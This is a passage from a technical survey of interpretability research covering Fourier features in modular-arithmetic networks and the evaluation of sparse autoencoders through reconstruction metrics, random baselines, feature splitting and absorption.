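With enough frequencies, the total has a high peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the highest score is at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10. The network outputs the number with the highest score, so its answer is still correct. He et al. also explained why different random starts lead to different frequencies. Several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows fastest.

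Two studies in 2025 questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza were really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that first-layer neurons in all the designs they tried receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. They describe the shared method as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers in a similar way, and the right answer is the one consistent with all of them. In deeper networks and those that learn their own embeddings, the number of frequencies grew only as the logarithm of the modulus.

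Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared 703 trained networks and found almost no difference between those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention. They also reanalysed one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a Clock, and its first-layer neurons showed the flat disc expected from averaging. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This counts against the original account of how the network combines its inputs, at least for networks like theirs, which worked modulo 59. The frequencies themselves have held up in all of these studies.

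### The same components in other networks

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) tracked hidden features while the training loss stayed nearly level. In 20 networks adding modulo 31, the loss varied by less than 8 per cent over a period they had chosen in advance. Over that period, the typical share of the neurons' variation that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 2 to 12 per cent, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

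A share of 12 per cent may sound low, but even an ideal network of squaring neurons would reach only 40 per cent. Squaring the sum of two waves gives

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = 1 + cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)) + ½·cos(2wa) + ½·cos(2wb)

Only the first wave on the right depends on a + b alone, and it accounts for two-fifths of the variation. The neuron creates all four waves by squaring an input that contained none of them, much as the crystal in a green laser pointer makes green light out of infrared.

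Similar components have appeared in quite different networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports between six and eight significant frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. The weight matrices had exactly two dimensions for each frequency, as a sine and a cosine would need. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network trained on more complicated arithmetic had a neuron whose inputs closely matched the predicted wave of frequency 11.

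The evidence from large language models is less direct, because they learn arithmetic along with everything else. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. The model uses one base-10 addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, so a researcher looking for a separate circular representation of the twelve months would have been looking for the wrong component.

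*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how the wrong analyser can hide a component. Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had applied the usual Fourier transform to such networks and concluded that the networks use all frequencies at once. Nguyen also found no key frequencies with that transform, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency.

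Nguyen then relabelled the inputs. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so each can take its exponent as a new label. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their labels. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their labels are 2 and 3. Their product, 243, is 3⁵ and equals 17 modulo 113, so 17 has the label 5. Once the inputs were sorted by label, the same Fourier transform showed four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons each responded mostly to one of them.

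Both analyses describe the same weights exactly, so the sum claim holds equally for each. Only the second is sparse, which supports a privilege claim for its frequencies. Nguyen did not test whether the network fails when those frequencies are removed, so the evidence for a unit claim is weaker than it is for addition.

Nguyen could choose the right transform because the task was multiplication, and mathematicians already know how to turn multiplication into addition. Nobody has a similar guide to what a language model does with ordinary text, so researchers train an analyser instead. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes one such analyser, a crosscoder, trained on the addition network. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that can learn one dictionary for several layers at once. This one was trained with a penalty that pushed each neuron to depend mainly on one of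 the crosscoder's features. Once the largest feature's share of a neuron passed about 60 per cent, the reconstruction error rose steeply. Each neuron in this network needs both the sine and the cosine of its frequency, so an analyser limited to one feature per neuron has to discard something the network uses.

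## Recombining the features, and random baselines that do almost as well

To run the recombination check, a researcher rebuilds each activation from the SAE's latents and compares the result with the original. A good match supports only the sum claim, just as the return to white fitted both Hooke's theory and Newton's. A poor match is more informative because it means the latents leave out part of what the layer holds, and no later check on those latents can find the missing part.

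### Variance explained and loss recovered

The usual first measure is explained variance. If h is an activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and h̄ is the average activation, then

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned the average activation every time would score 0.

For the second measure, the researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces h with ĥ at the chosen layer, and lets the later layers carry on from there. Researchers call this splicing. Let L be the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and L_zero its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Then

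loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L)

An SAE can explain almost all of the variance and recover none of the loss. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and its activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), all equally common. The later layers ignore the first number. They use the sign of the second to choose between two possible next words, giving the right word a probability of 0.9, or 0.5 if the second number is zero. An SAE that rebuilds the first number perfectly and sets the second to zero has a squared error of 1 on every activation. The total variance is 101, so the SAE explains about 99 per cent of it. But the loss rises from −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Setting the whole activation to zero gives the same loss, so the SAE has recovered none of it. An SAE that kept only the second number would explain about 1 per cent of the variance and recover all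 of the loss.

Loss recovered is the stricter measure because an SAE scores well on it only by preserving the parts of the activation that later layers use, even if those parts are small. Reconstructing large parts that those layers don't use does not improve the score.

The percentage also depends on the reference point. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction and 10 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 7.6 ÷ 8, or 95 per cent. If replacing every activation with the average one gives a loss of 6, the same SAE recovers only 3.6 ÷ 4, or 90 per cent. Shi and colleagues report that researchers use both references, so their scores are not comparable. The plain increase in loss avoids this problem. Here it is 0.4, so the probability the model gives to the right next token typically falls by a third.

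Both measures are averages, so they can hide rare failures. If the SAE omits something, and the omission raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. Anyone using latents to watch for deception should therefore measure the loss separately on texts that involve deception.

Real models can come surprisingly close to the two-number example. Many have "massive activations", very large values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, which often hardly depend on the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models a single direction carries up to 99.9 per cent of the variance. If that direction's share is w, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

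unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share ÷ (1 − w)

In the two-number example, w is 100/101 and the total unexplained share is 1/101, so the SAE has explained nothing outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They then removed that direction before training new SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where one direction dominated, splicing in the new SAEs raised the loss by up to 44 per cent less than splicing in the original ones.

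An SAE can also use much of its dictionary to represent something the model hardly uses. Shi and colleagues describe a layer in which the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The leftover error might be noise, features the SAE has not learned, or something a short list of directions cannot express. One way to find out is to measure how much of the error a linear rule can predict from the activation. In the two-number example, the SAE that drops the second number leaves the error (0, h₂), which is an exact linear function of (h₁, h₂). A linearly predictable error suggests that the SAE has missed whole directions.

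In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran this test on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of language models with public weights. Depending on the SAE, a linear rule predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed the same passages of text poorly.

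In the middle layers that they studied most closely, a larger dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This is about 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes anyone has measured, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6 per cent.

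The unpredictable part of the error does affect the model. Engels and colleagues spliced in reconstructions containing only one part of the error, and each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained new SAEs on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it somewhat less well and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned ordinary features. The unpredictable part may come from a component spread over many directions at once, or from features that lie along a curve and need a different direction at each point, but neither explanation is established.

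Some of the predictable error probably comes from the dictionary's limited capacity. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same model. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors, and a linear rule could predict less of the error that remained. A researcher interested in one subject may therefore get a more complete list of latents from an SAE trained only on that subject.

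### Good reconstructions of the wrong features

An SAE can have a low error without having found the right directions. To test whether an SAE finds them, researchers make synthetic activations by adding together features they have chosen, train an SAE on the sums, and check whether it recovers those features.

An SAE with the true features can even reconstruct the data worse than one without them. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand whose latents were exactly the true features. When they allowed it fewer active latents than the data had active features, a trained SAE reconstructed the data better by learning mixtures of features, so choosing between the two by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the correct one.

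Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test of this kind. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. To give the SAEs the best chance, they matched these numbers, using 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8 (an angle of less than about 37 degrees). The best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

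Every feature was equally common in the easier setting, while in the more realistic one a few were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of language. Korznikov and colleagues tried four types of SAE. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so the number kept per activation varies. JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each latent, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

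In the realistic setting, three of the four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK found 297 features and JumpReLU 225, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 43 per cent. In the easier setting, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 out of 3,200, even though they explained 67 per cent of the variance.

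TopK's success shows that the easier data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other types failed because of how they learn. TopK also did better than the other types on a second synthetic benchmark, in which the features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless attribute its advantage to the simplified data, because on a real model TopK did little better than its random baselines. But the tests on real models do not measure recovery, so they cannot show whether TopK recovers more features there too.

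The failure also occurs in SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 of them on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered all the features, and the runs matched only 0.4 per cent of them overall, under a strict standard that required a cosine of 0.95. The SAEs were also far from sparse, using between 75 and 125 latents when a typical activation had about eight active features. Any 64 independent directions can rebuild any activation in 64 dimensions exactly, so with that many active latents, near-perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the directions are right.

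### Dictionaries frozen at random

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check a method's results against them. They can instead compare the method with a version of itself that has had no chance to learn what is being tested.

Researchers who used probes had already met this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from a network's activations. The network could not have learned the labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Probes with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech very well, but they also did well on the random labels, so their high accuracy was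 weak evidence about the network. Linear probes were almost as accurate on the real task and much more selective.

Korznikov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the SAE itself. They fixed either the encoder or the dictionary of directions (the decoder) at random and trained the rest on real activations:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use them. This tests how much a score depends on having learned the directions.
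- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. This tests whether small adjustments are enough. The experimenters had noticed that an SAE's reconstruction stopped improving quickly after the first 5 per cent of training, when most directions had barely moved.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs excite each latent are random. Training sets only the thresholds and the directions. This tests how much a score depends on having learned when a latent should be active.

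Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The interpretability test covered 200 latents. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The probing test used the single latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a positive product review, and measured how well that latent classified new texts.

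To test causal editing, the experimenters copied the strengths of some latents from one word to another. After a successful edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

The best random baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. These pairs make the baselines look more uniformly successful than they were, because the best probing score and the best editing score come from different designs. The full results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs, are:

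| Design | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline equals the trained SAE in every column. In 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one, across two types of SAE, two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each design had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two designs are equally good.

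The probing result is still troubling, because the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest the gap is small because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is likely to contain one that correlates with any given concept by chance. When a probe could use the five best latents, the trained SAE's lead grew to 0.05.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its latents can still turn partway toward a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being free to line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without lining up exactly. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction r can point along 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every random r is nearly at right angles to a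 given feature, so u can point almost straight at the feature. The latent's cosine with the feature is then about 0.6, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.1.

The editing scores fit this reading. When the experimenters raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the largest cosine that a latent could reach with a feature fell from 0.6 to about 0.44 and 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. It was 0.562 when the same kind of random directions were completely frozen. The early drops are no larger than the variation between runs, but the overall decline suggests that the learned part of the directions contributed to editing performance.

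Shi and colleagues note that the editing scores of all the designs clustered near 0.5 at the other two layers, so only layer 12 provides much evidence about editing. They also note that a different causal test did distinguish learned from random directions. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They tested whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of switching to a sentence with different names. On this test, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than a trained one.

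### SAEs on untrained networks

Researchers can also randomise the model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained token embeddings. In a third they used the model as it was before training.

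They also ran a noise control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so tokens had no consistent representation for the SAE to find.

A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and randomised weights overlapped at many layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained models'. In the smallest models the trained version had a clearer lead, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

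Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison. A randomised model predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so there is almost no performance to recover.

The latents of the trained and randomised models did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one token or a few.

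A description such as "fires on the word Tuesday" is easy to write and check, which helps explain the high scores. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly accepts the result but attributes it partly to how the pipeline scores descriptions.

Untrained networks do much worse where the right answers are known and are not simply words. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, who used networks that predict chess moves. Karvonen's team reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 from the latents of a trained network, and 0.01 from those of an untrained network of the same design.

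### Whether the metrics or the SAEs are at fault

A random baseline can do well for legitimate reasons. Text is already sparse and structured before it reaches a network, since most words are absent from most sentences. A randomised network scrambles this structure but doesn't destroy it, so if an SAE finds a "Tuesday" latent in the network's activations, that latent reflects real structure in them. Heap and colleagues accept that such an SAE might accurately describe the simple computation that even a random network performs. The latent is evidence about the text and the network's design, but not about anything the network learned.

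The frozen SAEs have even more in common with the trained ones, because they receive activations from a fully trained model and their unfrozen half still learns from 500 million tokens. The random directions in the table's frozen decoder were also drawn to match the overall shape of real activations. When the directions were drawn evenly from every angle instead, the frozen decoder explained only 43 per cent of the variance.

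Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. For the tests on real models, this seems right. If a metric gives nearly the same score to learned and random directions, it cannot show whether the learned ones are correct. Shi and colleagues report direct evidence that one of these metrics, probing with a single latent, is insensitive. On synthetic data, it was more than 99 per cent accurate across a set of SAEs, although the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

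The synthetic results are harder to blame on the metrics, because the experimenters compared the latents with the true features directly, so they are evidence against the SAEs, or at least the types that failed. Even so, a poor dictionary can contain useful information. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses the directions from a trained SAE to start a slower method of finding features in small synthetic datasets. With a TopK SAE, agreement with the true features began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. With random directions, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

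Researchers also disagree about what it means when an SAE does worse than a good alternative. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new ways of disguising the request. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, and the best single latent did worse. Classifiers that used a few latents were almost perfect on familiar data but generalized less well to the new data, although the team had expected good latents to generalize better.

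The team took this as evidence that their SAEs had not found the concepts the task needed, though they allowed that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalize better. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. Poor reconstruction, however, does count against SAEs specifically. Marks is right that losing to a probe doesn't show that the latents are wrong, but it does mean that someone who only needs to detect harmful requests has little reason to train an SAE.

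### Choosing a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen designs alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and scoring them on the metrics the researcher uses to argue that the latents are meaningful. They advise repeating this with several random starts and comparing the SAE with the frozen designs on each metric separately, without combining the results into a single pass or fail.

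The most important comparison depends on the claim. If a researcher says that a latent reflects something the model learned, the natural baseline is a randomised model. If that baseline keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison shows what the later layers add. The random weights should also match the trained weights in size. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did, so an unmatched baseline would have been too easy to beat.

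Researchers should test a claim about the latents' directions against an SAE with a frozen decoder, and a claim about when the latents are active against one with a frozen encoder. If they claim that the SAE is useful for some task, they should compare it with the best simple method available, often a linear probe, because beating random directions is too low a standard.

A baseline should also be able to use any easy way of getting a high score. In the chess study, latents from the first layer seemed to reconstruct the board fairly well, scoring 0.52, although probes found little information about the board in that layer. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so a fixed guess was often right. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

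Finally, a random comparison must resemble real data. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size, which made the errors look unusually harmful. Later researchers replaced the random changes with steps from one real activation towards another, and these were as harmful as the SAE errors. The original random changes were too mild a comparison because the model rarely uses most random directions.

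## Decomposing a single feature again

Newton sent a single colour through a second prism to see whether it would spread further. The second-decomposition check applies the same test to a latent. A researcher can examine whether the latent's direction is a sum of a few more basic directions, or whether the inputs on which it fires fall into several kinds.

The SAE that produced the latent can't serve as the second analyser, because splitting the latent never lowers its L1 penalty, however compound the latent is. The SAE's directions all have length one, so the latent needs a strength of exactly 1 to represent its own direction. Any combination of other latents that adds up to that direction has a total strength of at least 1, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. Newton could use two similar prisms because he had not fitted either to the light.

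### Training an autoencoder on another's directions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. Their training examples were the directions of the 49,152 latents in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and used about four of them per latent. There were about 21 latents for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE couldn't copy the latents one by one and had to find directions that many of them share.

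One of the 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, the 2024 forum post in which much the same team first described the method, gives this decomposition:

Einstein ≈ 0.31·(science and scientists) + 0.30·(prominent figures) + 0.25·(astronomy) + 0.21·(German names and words) + 0.20·(electricity and energy) + 0.19·(words starting with a capital E)

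A latent for rugby split into components for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities in general. A latent for the Android operating system split into components for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 random latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The test is fairly lenient, because the model had written each part's description after seeing the latents that contain it, including the right answer.

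The meta-SAE explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, far more than chance. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction. The latents therefore share parts, but nearly half of the variance is unexplained. According to the forum post, "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may itself be divisible.

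The parts also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from smaller SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Anyone who already has a small SAE for the same layer could probably use it as the second analyser.

### Trying out the parts of a label

An informal test posted on a forum started from the inputs instead. The experimenter sampled latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and asked ChatGPT to break each latent's label into five parts, as "Einstein" might be broken into "German", "physicist" and so on. ChatGPT then wrote three sentences for each part, and the experimenter checked whether the latent fired on them.

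About 35 per cent of the latents fired on sentences for every part. Others fired on only some parts. One latent, labelled as being about Danish history and politics, responded mainly to war, especially the German occupation. Around a third never fired, partly because ChatGPT had described things like curly braces in words instead of typing them.

These results are better evidence about the labels than about whether the latents are compound. An Einstein latent made of "German" and "physicist" should not fire on a sentence about a German baker, because it should fire only when most of its parts are present. A latent that fires on every part separately may just be broad. The test is better at finding labels that are too wide, as with the Danish latent.

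### One latent for a red triangle

A latent can be compound in several ways. The simplest is composition, where one latent stands for a combination of features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three directions for colours and three for shapes. Every object has one colour and one shape, so a dictionary of six latents can describe any object with two of them. A dictionary of nine can give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent and describe any object with just one.

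The L1 penalty favours the nine compounds because one latent for a pair of features needs less total strength than two separate latents (about 1.41 instead of 2). The features only need to occur together, so this happens even if they are uncorrelated, with red no more common among triangles than among squares.

"Red triangle" is easy to label and fires on exactly one kind of thing, so a check of its label would find nothing wrong. Newton's compound green similarly looks like a single colour until a prism separates it into yellow and blue. A meta-SAE with six directions could likewise separate the nine compounds, since each is a colour plus a shape, rescaled to length one. But unlike the compound green, which any good prism separates, "red triangle" stays whole in the large dictionary and splits only in a smaller one.

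### One latent becomes several

Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a small one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

Punctuation makes a convenient worked example. Suppose a network represents a comma as p + c₁, a full stop as p + c₂ and a question mark as p + c₃, where p means "punctuation" and all four directions are at right angles with length one. The options are:

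| Dictionary | Squared error per mark | Total strength per mark |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, the best single direction | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Three latents, one for each mark | 0 | 1.41 |
| Four latents: p, c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0 | 2 |

An SAE with enough latents will replace the single latent with three. The fourth, "punctuation", would be redundant, so it disappears from the dictionary even though the network has a direction for it. That direction is still a component of each of the three latents, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

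A meta-SAE can sometimes recover the part that split latents share. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a latent for the word "talk" had a single part, "talking/speaking". In a dictionary twice the size, it split into seven latents, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" in phrases like "let's talk about". All the latents the post lists kept the "talking/speaking" part, and most added others, such as "verbs used as nouns". The one for "talking" as in "talking point" also had a part for profanity. This meta-SAE was trained on eight dictionaries of different sizes, so the "talk" direction probably appeared in its training data several times, which made it more likely to get its own part.

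Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that splitting of this kind follows from the training objective. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the best possible dictionary cannot contain both as separate latents. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small. No pair broke this rule on the kind of text used in training, but some did when the same SAE processed code, or French and German Wikipedia. So a missing general latent is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

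Splitting also has no natural end. Suppose an activation uses two latents at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4, for a total strength of 7. A new latent pointing in the activation's direction needs a strength of only 5. With an unlimited dictionary, the solution with the lowest total strength gives every activation its own latent, except where several activations point the same way and can share one. Similarly, a narrower slit always divides green light from a continuous spectrum into narrower bands. The slit's width affects the number of bands but not the order of the colours.

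A heavy penalty can have the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with k members active at once, each differing from the shared "fruit" direction by a residual of length α. If every active latent costs λ, then coding each member separately costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared direction is cheaper when

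λ > α²·k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. The choice between one broad latent and three narrow ones can therefore depend on a setting the researcher picks.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent survives in the dictionary but falls silent on certain inputs, where a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain it with the feature "starts with S" and the word "short". Let s be the direction for the letter and w the direction for the word, at right angles to each other. The network represents "sand" as s (plus things that don't matter here) and "short" as s + w. Two latents can then reconstruct both words perfectly in either of these ways:

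| | Strengths on "sand" | Strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: directions s and w | S latent 1, "short" latent 0 | S latent 1, "short" latent 1 |
| Absorbed: directions s and s + w | S latent 1, "short" latent 0 | S latent 0, "short" latent 1 |

Absorption reduces the total on "short" from 2 to 1. If the SAE must keep its directions at length one, the "short" latent needs a strength of 1.41, which is still less than 2. The S latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is short".

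Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only with a general one, the general latent developed this gap. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

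They then looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which reflects both how many such words it catches and how few others it wrongly flags, was 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe correctly detected its first letter. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's S direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the S direction as the main latent does.

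They also checked that the model used this hidden component. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than removing any other latent did. But when they first took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent still carried the model's information about the first letter, even though its label doesn't mention it.

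Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place, so it probably misses many milder cases. They distinguish absorption from harmless splitting, such as when one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l together cover every instance of the letter.

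Turning off the S latent still leaves S in the "short" latent, just as some red remains in the yellow of a poor spectrum. Better separation reduces this stray light, but absorption became more common as dictionaries grew larger and sparser. A researcher therefore can't assume that a better SAE of the same type will fix the problem. If a "deception" latent had the same kind of gap, an alarm based on it would miss any form of deception common enough to have its own latent.

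Changing the training objective helps a lot. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on, so the early latents couldn't leave gaps for later ones to fill. With about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the standard SAE. Its reconstructions were slightly less accurate, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72.

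In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin later found that two common measures of how well SAEs isolate concepts are unreliable, and that the other measures in the same benchmark are noisier than researchers had assumed. The nested SAE had done best on both unreliable measures, so those results are now weak evidence that it isolates concepts better. The difference in absorption is probably too large to be explained by noise.

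Absorption may also explain part of the Einstein decomposition. SAE training favors putting "starts with a capital E" inside "Einstein" for the same reason it favors putting "starts with S" inside "short". If absorption happened here, the meta-SAE is separating features that the first SAE merged, and we learn little from the decomposition about how the network represents Einstein.

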